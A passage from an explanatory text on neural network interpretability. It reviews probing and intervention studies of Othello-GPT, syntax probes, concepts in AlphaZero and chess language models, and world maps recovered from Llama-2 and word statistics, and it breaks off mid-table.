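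This also explains why linear probes with colour labels still got about three-quarters of the squares right. An empty square is empty whoever moves next. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

Nanda found the relative code by looking at individual neurons. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. He then kept the colour labels but trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, and it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on positions where the other player was to move, provided he reversed its answers.

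Both sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Changing them therefore affected only whether a linear probe could recover the board state, not how much information the network held about it. Encoding discs relative to the player whose turn it is makes sense because swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. This symmetry comes from the rules of the game, and it is useful because the designers chose to have one network predict both players' moves.

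Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The colour labels also made a weak result look better than it was. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a baseline that didn't use Othello-GPT. It used a record of who had placed each disc and when, but never turned any discs over. With colour labels, the baseline got 80% of squares right and a linear probe on Othello-GPT got 74%, so the probe's score was no evidence that the network kept track of captures. With relative labels, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

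### Changing the board inside the network

Researchers ran an intervention to test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes can read. They changed the model's activations and checked whether its predictions changed to match.

After black's opening at C5, for example, white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose a researcher leaves the input moves unchanged but edits the activations so that a probe reads the black disc on D4 as white. If the network chooses moves from this internal board, it should stop predicting C4, keep predicting C6 and E6, and start predicting B6, D6 and F6.

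Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square matched the state they wanted, then repeated this at each later layer. They counted an error for every legal move missing from the network's top predictions and every illegal move among them. Over 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where the edited board could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the network's training data led to such boards, so it could not have memorised the right moves for them.

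The method left room for doubt, because repeated small adjustments can push activations into a state that the network would never reach by itself. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They took the direction their linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square and added it to the activations at every layer:

new *h* = *h* + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Since one addition per layer worked as well as many small adjustments, the probe's directions are more likely to be the ones the network uses.

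Interventions also show in which layers the board representation affects the next move. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the edits had the most effect in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although the probes were close to their highest accuracy there. The network has probably already used the board by then. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone could easily pick one where the board no longer affects the move.

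A single-layer network was a clearer case of unused information. Linear probes read the board from it with roughly 90% accuracy, about the same as at the first layer of the eight-layer network. Even the smallest single-layer version played legal moves about 95% of the time. But editing the network's internal representation of the board had no useful effect on its predictions, so it must have produced its moves some other way.

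Even the full network does not always depend on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probe first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then, and a move to any of them is more likely to be legal, so simpler clues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, giving an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

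Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, have since found that linear probes can also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and three kinds of illegal move from each other. They also measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, which requires no labels. The shift was larger for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They have not yet tested whether the network uses any of this information, so the findings cover only what researchers can decode.

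### Changing the tokens and the rules

Interventions show which internal structure a network uses, but not which source produced that structure. To investigate this, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the training data. In one experiment, they kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stood for which square. They trained one network on games in both the normal and the scrambled vocabulary, then compared the directions that linear probes found for each.

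At first the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same treatment raised it to only 0.68 for unrelated directions. Chawla and colleagues also found one rotation that worked across layers. When they gave the network ordinary games and applied this rotation to its activations at almost any layer, it predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary. The tokens affected which directions the network used to represent the board, but not how those directions were arranged relative to one another.

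The other experiments kept the tokens and changed the rules. In one game, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line changed colour. In another, trapped discs disappeared, and a player could move next to any disc of their own. The same list of moves could lead to different boards in different games, and linear probes accurately read the board for each game. In a network trained on two games, directions learned from ordinary Othello could edit the board of the other game almost as well as that game's own directions.

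Together, these results indicate that the board comes from the rules that generated the games. Changing the rules changed the board's contents, while the designers' choice of tokens had no lasting effect on its arrangement.

A network trained on human games may learn a less dependable board. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. Two openings can lead to the same board, so the same moves should be legal after both, but the network sometimes predicted a move after one opening and not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Expert players reach only a narrow range of positions, and a network can predict their games partly from their habits of play. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were about 90% accurate on a network trained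 on such games, so probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that the board is coherent.

### One board or many local rules

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and has to process up to 59 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time and must compute it in some other way.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows a simple rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule is only approximate because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so other parts of the network have to correct its errors.

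To look for such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". Trees with at most four questions in a row explained 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7). This search depended on the earlier discovery about labels, because the trees took the relative labels as input. With only colours as input, a rule that is short in terms of "mine" and "yours" would need extra questions about whose turn it is.

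They then tested whether these neurons affect moves. For each square, they picked a line of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to that line. They compared the effect in target positions, where that line made the move legal, with the effect in positions where a different line did. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.76% of the comparison positions. The rules clearly matter, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

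A network can use many local rules and still keep a single representation of the board. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes that were 99.4% accurate, then removed the directions those probes used and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than chance among three labels. If the network had kept a second linear copy of the board, they should have found it. The evidence fits a network in which many small rules write to one shared board and others read from it.

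That board also has more structure than a list of separate facts. The usual linear probes learn 192 directions separately, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with the three labels. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each label, and a rule for combining them. It also reached 99% accuracy, with little more than half as many adjustable numbers, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible.

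Lee and colleagues could calculate the ordinary probe directions from their new probe, so they could not use accuracy to choose between the two descriptions. A researcher who used only the ordinary probe would have missed the shared structure. The new probe needed just two dimensions to represent the three labels for every square, which would be a strange coincidence if the network stored the squares in unrelated ways.

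All these results come from small networks built for the purpose. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on human text was little help, and with 20,000 synthetic games, six of the seven made more illegal moves if they had been pretrained.

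Yuan and Søgaard compared the models without board labels. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two sets became. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regarded as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes could give.

The comparison avoids having to choose between colours and relative labels, but it doesn't show what the models have in common. Two networks that tracked only the latest move and the move number would probably also look alike. The compared models had learned from just 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so whatever they shared was not yet a reliable board. The probes and interventions on Othello-GPT are better evidence of a board because they test specific claims about specific squares.

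### Two ways to draw a sentence

In Othello, the rules determine the correct board. Linguists who look for grammar in a network have no single correct answer to check against, because they disagree about how to describe a sentence. One common description is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for such trees in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). It applies a linear map *B* to the activations of two words, *i* and *j*, and measures the squared distance between the results:

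distance(i, j) = ‖*B*(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Training adjusts *B* so that this distance matches the number of links between the words in the tree. From ELMo and BERT, the probe recovered much of the trees that linguists had drawn, far more than it did from simple baselines.

The result depends on which trees the researcher supplies. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Artur Kulmizev and colleagues scored the same models against two annotation schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) gives priority to words with content, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) often puts grammatical words such as prepositions and auxiliaries above them. In "The cat sat on the mat", UD links "sat" directly to "mat", and "on" depends on "mat". SUD links "sat" to "on", and "mat" depends on "on". The number of links between words changes accordingly:

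| Pair | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| sat–mat | 1 | 2 |
| sat–on | 2 | 1 |
| on–mat | 1 | 1 |

A program can convert one scheme into the other almost completely, as with the labels for Othello discs. Kulmizev and colleagues found that both BERT and ELMo fitted UD better overall, though this varied by language and layer. The sentences and models were the same for both schemes, so the difference must come from how well each set of trees suits the activations and the probe.

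The strength of the models' preference for UD was correlated with differences in the shape of the trees, so the preference alone doesn't show that the models analyse sentences the way UD does. SUD tends to produce longer chains of words and therefore taller trees. In the example, the second "the" is two links below "sat" in UD and three in SUD. Short, bushy trees may be easier for a probe to reproduce than tall ones, whatever the network has learned about grammar.

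A fairer comparison would use sentences whose trees have the same height and a similar number of branches in both schemes. If UD still fitted better, the shape of the trees could no longer explain why. To show that a model uses UD's links, researchers would also need an intervention for which the two schemes predict different words. Othello's rules determine the legal moves for every edited board, but the choice between two trees for the same sentence often doesn't affect which word comes next.

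## Chess concepts in a network that never saw a human game

The language models in these grammar studies learned from sentences that people wrote, so it is not very surprising that human grammatical categories partly fit them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks contain human concepts only because people usually produce the training data and, for networks that classify things, also choose the categories.

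Testing this requires a network that has mastered something people have studied closely, without learning it from them. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. It never saw records of human games, which can pass human concepts to a chess network as human text can to a language model.

### How AlphaZero learns

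AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself, with 800 search simulations before each move.
2. The network learns to predict the search's choice of moves and the result of the game.
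3. After every 1,000 training steps, the improved network takes over the job of generating games.

All weights start at random values, so the first games consist of random moves. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved copies along the way.

AlphaZero's designers still gave it the rules of chess, which the search uses to determine which moves are legal and who has won. They also chose the network's input, which consists of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve grids mark where the pieces are, one for each type of piece on each side. Other grids give details such as castling rights. A probe that finds the white king's position inside the network has therefore only recovered part of the input.

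AlphaZero's designers also labeled each piece in the input as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and they rotated the board when Black was to move. AlphaZero was therefore given the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT had to learn.

The network's 20 main layers keep the shape of a chessboard, with 256 numbers for every square. They consist of convolutions, which compute each square's new numbers from that square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. The output format lists 73 kinds of move from each square, including straight lines and knight's moves, so the designers also built in some of the geometry of chess moves.

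### Probing for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. Its hand-written evaluation function scores a position on features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and threats, and combines the scores into a total. They also wrote 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

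The test positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. For most concepts, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy of the network.

Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, they used sparse probes, which minimise

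mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The second term penalises every nonzero weight, with strength set by the constant λ, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The score for numerical concepts was R². For yes-or-no concepts it was twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0.

One control trained the same probes on the raw input, and a second trained them to predict random numbers. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with the untrained network. Probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere, and probes on the raw input and the untrained network also scored low for many concepts.

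The results varied widely between concepts:

| Concept | How well probes recovered it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | R² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Can the player capture the opponent's queen? | High accuracy, which builds up over the early layers |
| Could the opponent give checkmate next move? | High accuracy, which rises throughout the network |
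| Stockfish's score for threats | Relatively low, with a peak in an early layer and a sharp drop later |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low even in the best layer |

For a few concepts, the sparse probes scored close to zero in every layer. Pawn concepts were especially common among these, possibly because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe needs more non-zero weights to cover them. When a sparse probe fails, it is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

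Many concepts became easier to recover at around 32,000 steps. The score for Stockfish's total was very low early on, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network also went from treating all first moves almost equally to favouring standard ones.

A rising score means that a simple probe can extract the concept more easily. The network has not gained information about the position, because the input already describes it completely. For example, the count of each player's pieces was easy to predict from the raw input, but the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. A linear probe with no sparsity penalty could have computed that difference from the start, since it is a weighted sum of the input numbers, but training made it available from fewer activations.

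### Rules, design or choice of concepts

AlphaZero cannot have learned any of these concepts from human games. They must come from the game itself, the designers' choices and the researchers' choices, and how much each source contributes varies by concept.

Stockfish's total score is the most impressive match in the table, but other matches are more informative. The score estimates who is winning, which is exactly what AlphaZero's designers trained the network to predict. Two good estimates of the same thing should agree, whether or not the programs reach them in the same way.

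The values of the pieces are better evidence of domain structure. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the winner from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights in their formula were close to the values chess players commonly use, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. The input doesn't give a queen a higher value than a knight, since both appear as a 1 on a grid. The network must have learned their relative values from which positions led to wins, which depends on the rules.

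Repeated training runs also help separate what the game determines from what it leaves open. A second run developed the chess concepts in much the same way as the first, but preferences for opening moves varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good, though for many years people thought one was slightly worse. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high.

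AlphaZero's first moves as White became less varied as it trained, while those in recorded human games became more varied over time. AlphaZero started with a uniform choice among the 20 possible first moves, which has an entropy (a measure of variety) of 4.32 bits, and narrowed to about 2.86 bits. Human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The pre-1800 figure comes from only 135 games.

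Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to test. A probe for king safety can show that AlphaZero's activations contain something like king safety, but testing a list of human concepts cannot show how much the network represents that is not on the list. Probe accuracy usually stopped rising after about ten layers, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list mostly covers the earlier half of the network.

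Some mismatches reflect how Stockfish works. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe was most wrong about the total score. In all twelve where it favoured White too much, Black's queen could be captured, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to look ahead a little. The probe's errors therefore seem to come from a difference in how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation. The fit with Stockfish's threats score also declined as AlphaZero became stronger.

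The test positions can also mislead because some arrangements of pieces tend to occur together in human games. McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces tended to be on the board when individual units were active. One first-layer unit responded to a pattern near the centre, but its activity also correlated with rooks on the distant squares a1 and a8. The unit receives information only from the squares around e4, so it could not have detected the rooks. In human games, that central pattern occurs mostly in certain openings, before the rooks have moved.

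McGrath and colleagues wrote that no particular R² marks the point at which a network has a concept, and that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. They also did not test whether AlphaZero uses the concepts, partly because chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

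### A test without human positions

A study of the board game Hex used no human games, even for its test positions. Players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain wins. Beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. This follows from the rules and doesn't depend on people having named the pattern.

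Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed a self-play network for nine such concepts. They generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing its pattern in different locations and adding random pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells so that the boards contained the same information but no longer made sense in Hex. Probes did better on the original boards than on the rearranged ones.

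Lovering and colleagues also built positions in which the program could win only by using a particular pattern. By the end of training, it could use all seven patterns that help connect pieces. The search found the right moves earlier in training than the network did by itself, which suggests that the network learned these patterns by imitating the search. But every one of these positions could also be described as one where the program needed to interrupt the opponent's nearly finished chain, so it may not have treated the patterns as separate concepts.

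### Looking for concepts that people lack

The nine Hex patterns were still human concepts. Researchers can rely less on lists of such concepts by first finding recurring patterns in the activations and then interpreting them. When McGrath and colleagues tried this on AlphaZero, they found a pattern in the first layer that tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and another in the third layer that tracked how many enemy pieces could reach each square. They could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

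Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero specifically for concepts that human players do not have. They first fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary:

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
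|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games were no more varied than human games in the network's input, but their activations at layer 19 were about 5% more varied. Schut and colleagues took this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. The evidence is indirect, because both sets of activations come from a network trained only on its own games. The network may make finer distinctions among the kinds of position most common in its training.

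To find individual concepts, they used the search. AlphaZero considers many continuations from a position and chooses one. If it chooses a line because the line increases some concept, then activations along that line should contain more of the concept than activations along a rejected line. Schut and colleagues looked for the sparsest direction *v* that satisfies

*v* · *h*(chosen line, move *t*) ≥ *v* · *h*(rejected line, move *t*)

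for every move *t* up to a set depth. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. No human label enters this calculation. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late.

They checked the general method on concepts with human labels. At layer 19, the directions it found ranked unseen positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were present, and 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts. They also intervened on the network's activations, a kind of test the earlier AlphaZero study lacked. Pushing the activations towards the direction for a strategic theme could make the network solve more puzzles on that theme, especially when the direction had ranked unseen positions accurately. Some of these directions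 therefore affect AlphaZero's moves.

The search without labels produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of the concept, and trained it on a few of them. It had to improve on other such positions, and they compared it with a copy trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
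- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

Even this search reflects the researchers' choices. It can find only concepts that correspond to a single sparse direction, and its first filter favours concepts that a network can learn from a few examples.

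### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved a set of puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. Each stage usually had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players what the concepts were.

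Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give the scores without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

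One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and stands better, because the pawn on h6 has weakened the black king's defences. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the way the plan combined them seemed new. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards.

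The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They had no comparison group like the network student's, which trained on random positions. Studying any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have prompted them to look for more. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's move. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well, having co-written the earlier study of its concepts.

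Some of AlphaZero's concepts that seem beyond human chess may reflect its designers' training target rather than chess itself. Schut and colleagues point out that its training doesn't reward winning quickly, so it sometimes chooses slow plans where people would simplify the position and finish the game. It also learns to play against an equally strong opponent, whereas people may set traps for a weaker one.

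### What human games add

By contrast, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks only on human games. They read 16 million games from the website Lichess as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Unlike AlphaZero, they received neither the rules nor a representation of the board. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

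Linear probes on this network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen also removed a piece from the network's internal board while leaving the text of the game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. The first figure was low because he chose a piece that the network was about to move. The edit also blurred the network's record of other pieces.

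The Othello network trained on championship games had a much less reliable internal representation of the board. This raised the possibility that networks learn the board poorly from human games. Karvonen suspected that the Othello dataset was too small, and his own set of chess games was about 120 times larger. His result fits that explanation, but he changed the game as well as the amount of data.

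The network also learned something about the players from the human games. Karvonen trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on the network with random weights. A player's strength helps predict the next move because weak and strong players make different moves.

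Changing this estimate changed how well the network played. Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, where the network beat the weakest setting of Stockfish only 16.7% of the time. The random moves may have resembled a beginner's play, which would have led the network to predict a beginner's next move. When he pushed its activations towards high skill, it won 43.2% of the games, and when he pushed them towards low skill, it won 5.9%. From the normal starting position, the push towards high skill raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

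A player's rating is a fact about people and isn't part of the rules of chess. Estimating it would help AlphaZero little, because the same program plays both sides of its training games. An internal estimate of a player's rating is the clearest example here of structure that comes from human records.

The two networks differ too much for a comparison between them to show how human games affect chess concepts in general. AlphaZero receives the board as input and has to learn to evaluate it, while Karvonen's network has to infer the board from the game's moves. A fair comparison would require training the same architecture with the same input format, once on human games and once on self-play, and running the same probes on the same positions.

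### Learning by moving around

Researchers can also remove human material outside competitive games, though the results are less striking. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) trained a small network on the experience of a simulated agent that moved at random through an empty grid. The network saw the few squares in front of the agent and learned to predict how its own encoding of that view would change after each action. It received no language or reward.

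After training, a linear probe correctly identified which of four directions the agent was facing 64.7% of the time. The figure was already 54.7% for an untrained network, so most of the gain over the 25% expected by chance came from the view and the architecture. Fang also used RSA to compare similarities between the network's internal states with the agent's positions on the grid. The correlation rose from 0.029 without training to 0.144 with it, which is still weak. Learning without human data produced some spatial structure here, but far less than the rules of chess produced in AlphaZero.

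## Maps and timelines recovered from text-trained models

Fang's agent learned about space by moving through it, whereas a language model can learn about places only from what people write. Researchers have still drawn a recognisable map of the world from one model's activations, but they disagree about how much this shows. People write about neighbouring places in similar words, so a probe might locate a city just from the words used to write about it. A later study ran the same probes on simple word statistics to test how well places can be located this way.

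### A world map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) made the strongest case for an internal map in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They concluded that the evidence favours the view that language models learn something more coherent that reflects the real world, rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

They compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates, and ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They kept the activation at the last token of the name and trained a ridge probe to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. Like the sparse probes in the AlphaZero study, a ridge probe is a linear probe with a penalty on its weights. The penalty is on their squares, which keeps the weights small but still lets the probe use every activation. These are the R² values on held-out names for the smallest and largest models, with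 7 and 70 billion weights:

| List | Names | Example | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Stephen King's *It* | 0.79 | 0.89 |
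| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | (a full headline) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. Pythia, another family of open models, did clearly worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

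They also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and tested a few by changing their activations. Fixing one "time neuron" in the 7B model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Switching off one "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences about the oldest cities or tallest volcanoes there, and switching off another made it worse at predicting the codes for tropical climates. The model therefore uses some of this information, but a rough idea of the region is enough to predict "Europe" or a climate code.

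### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, which is active for places in that country and for no others. A probe could then compute

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

where each bracket is 1 or 0. It would put every French town at the centre of France and still draw a good world map. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the layout of the countries from the researchers' coordinates.

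To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate those places. They measured proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was held out of training. Holding out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. Holding out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing.

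The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction from the others, but often in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional memberships could still explain the result. For example, a feature for "Western Europe" would let a probe trained on Spain and Belgium make a fair guess about France.

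### Maps from newspapers

Researchers had recovered maps from text long before large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that people mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They took samples from three American newspapers of the mid-1990s and located 50 large US cities by latent semantic analysis, an early way of making static embeddings:

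1. Count how often each word occurs in each paragraph, giving more weight to informative words.
2. Compress the table of counts so that each word has 300 numbers. Words from similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never share a paragraph.
3. Compute the similarity between every pair of cities.
4. Arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones are close together. This step is called multidimensional scaling.

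The researcher uses coordinates only at the end, to compare this arrangement with a real map. No probe is trained on them, so the objection about countries doesn't apply in the same form. The overall correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on paper, their average map scored 0.56 on this measure, although their latitudes and longitudes were much more accurate when scored separately.

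Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, and that format alone could have produced the result. Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, so the newspaper format does not fully explain the result.

The errors also depended on the newspaper. The *Los Angeles Times* gave the least accurate positions for western cities, but more accurate positions than the two New York papers for cities in the Northeast and Midwest. The cities' actual locations were the same for all three papers, so these differences must come from the text.

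Multidimensional scaling also can't determine which way is north, because a map with north and south reversed fits the similarities just as well. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022) describes this lack of absolute location as a gap in the earlier work, but argues that forming a geographical map still requires no dedicated spatial computation.

### Why Middle-earth is a useful test

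*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) applied the same idea to Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Louwerse and Benesh could predict the positions of cities on the map of Middle-earth from how often the cities' names occurred together in these books.

Journalists live in the country they write about, and its trade, weather and sports leagues all influence which cities they mention together. Middle-earth is fictional, so any layout the method recovers must come from the wording of the books. A map can therefore emerge from text about a place no writer has observed, as long as the author keeps the layout consistent. The plot probably helps, since Tolkien's characters travel mostly on foot and pass through neighbouring places in the same chapters.

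The test works because the researchers controlled all the text the method used. A modern language model would be a poor subject, since its training data probably include fan sites that describe the map directly.

Louwerse and Benesh also compared people who had read the books with people who had memorised the map. The two groups placed the cities very similarly, but the word statistics predicted the readers' answers better than the map group's. This suggests that people may pick up some geography from word statistics too.

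Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, investigated which property of text makes these maps possible. They invented maps with 20 cities and generated sentences such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". In one condition, every pair of cities appeared equally often. In the other, nearby pairs appeared more often than distant ones. The table gives the correlations between the real maps and those recovered with GloVe, a common method for making static embeddings:

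| Layout of cities | Equal, near/far | Equal, compass directions | Nearby more often, near/far | Nearby more often, compass directions |
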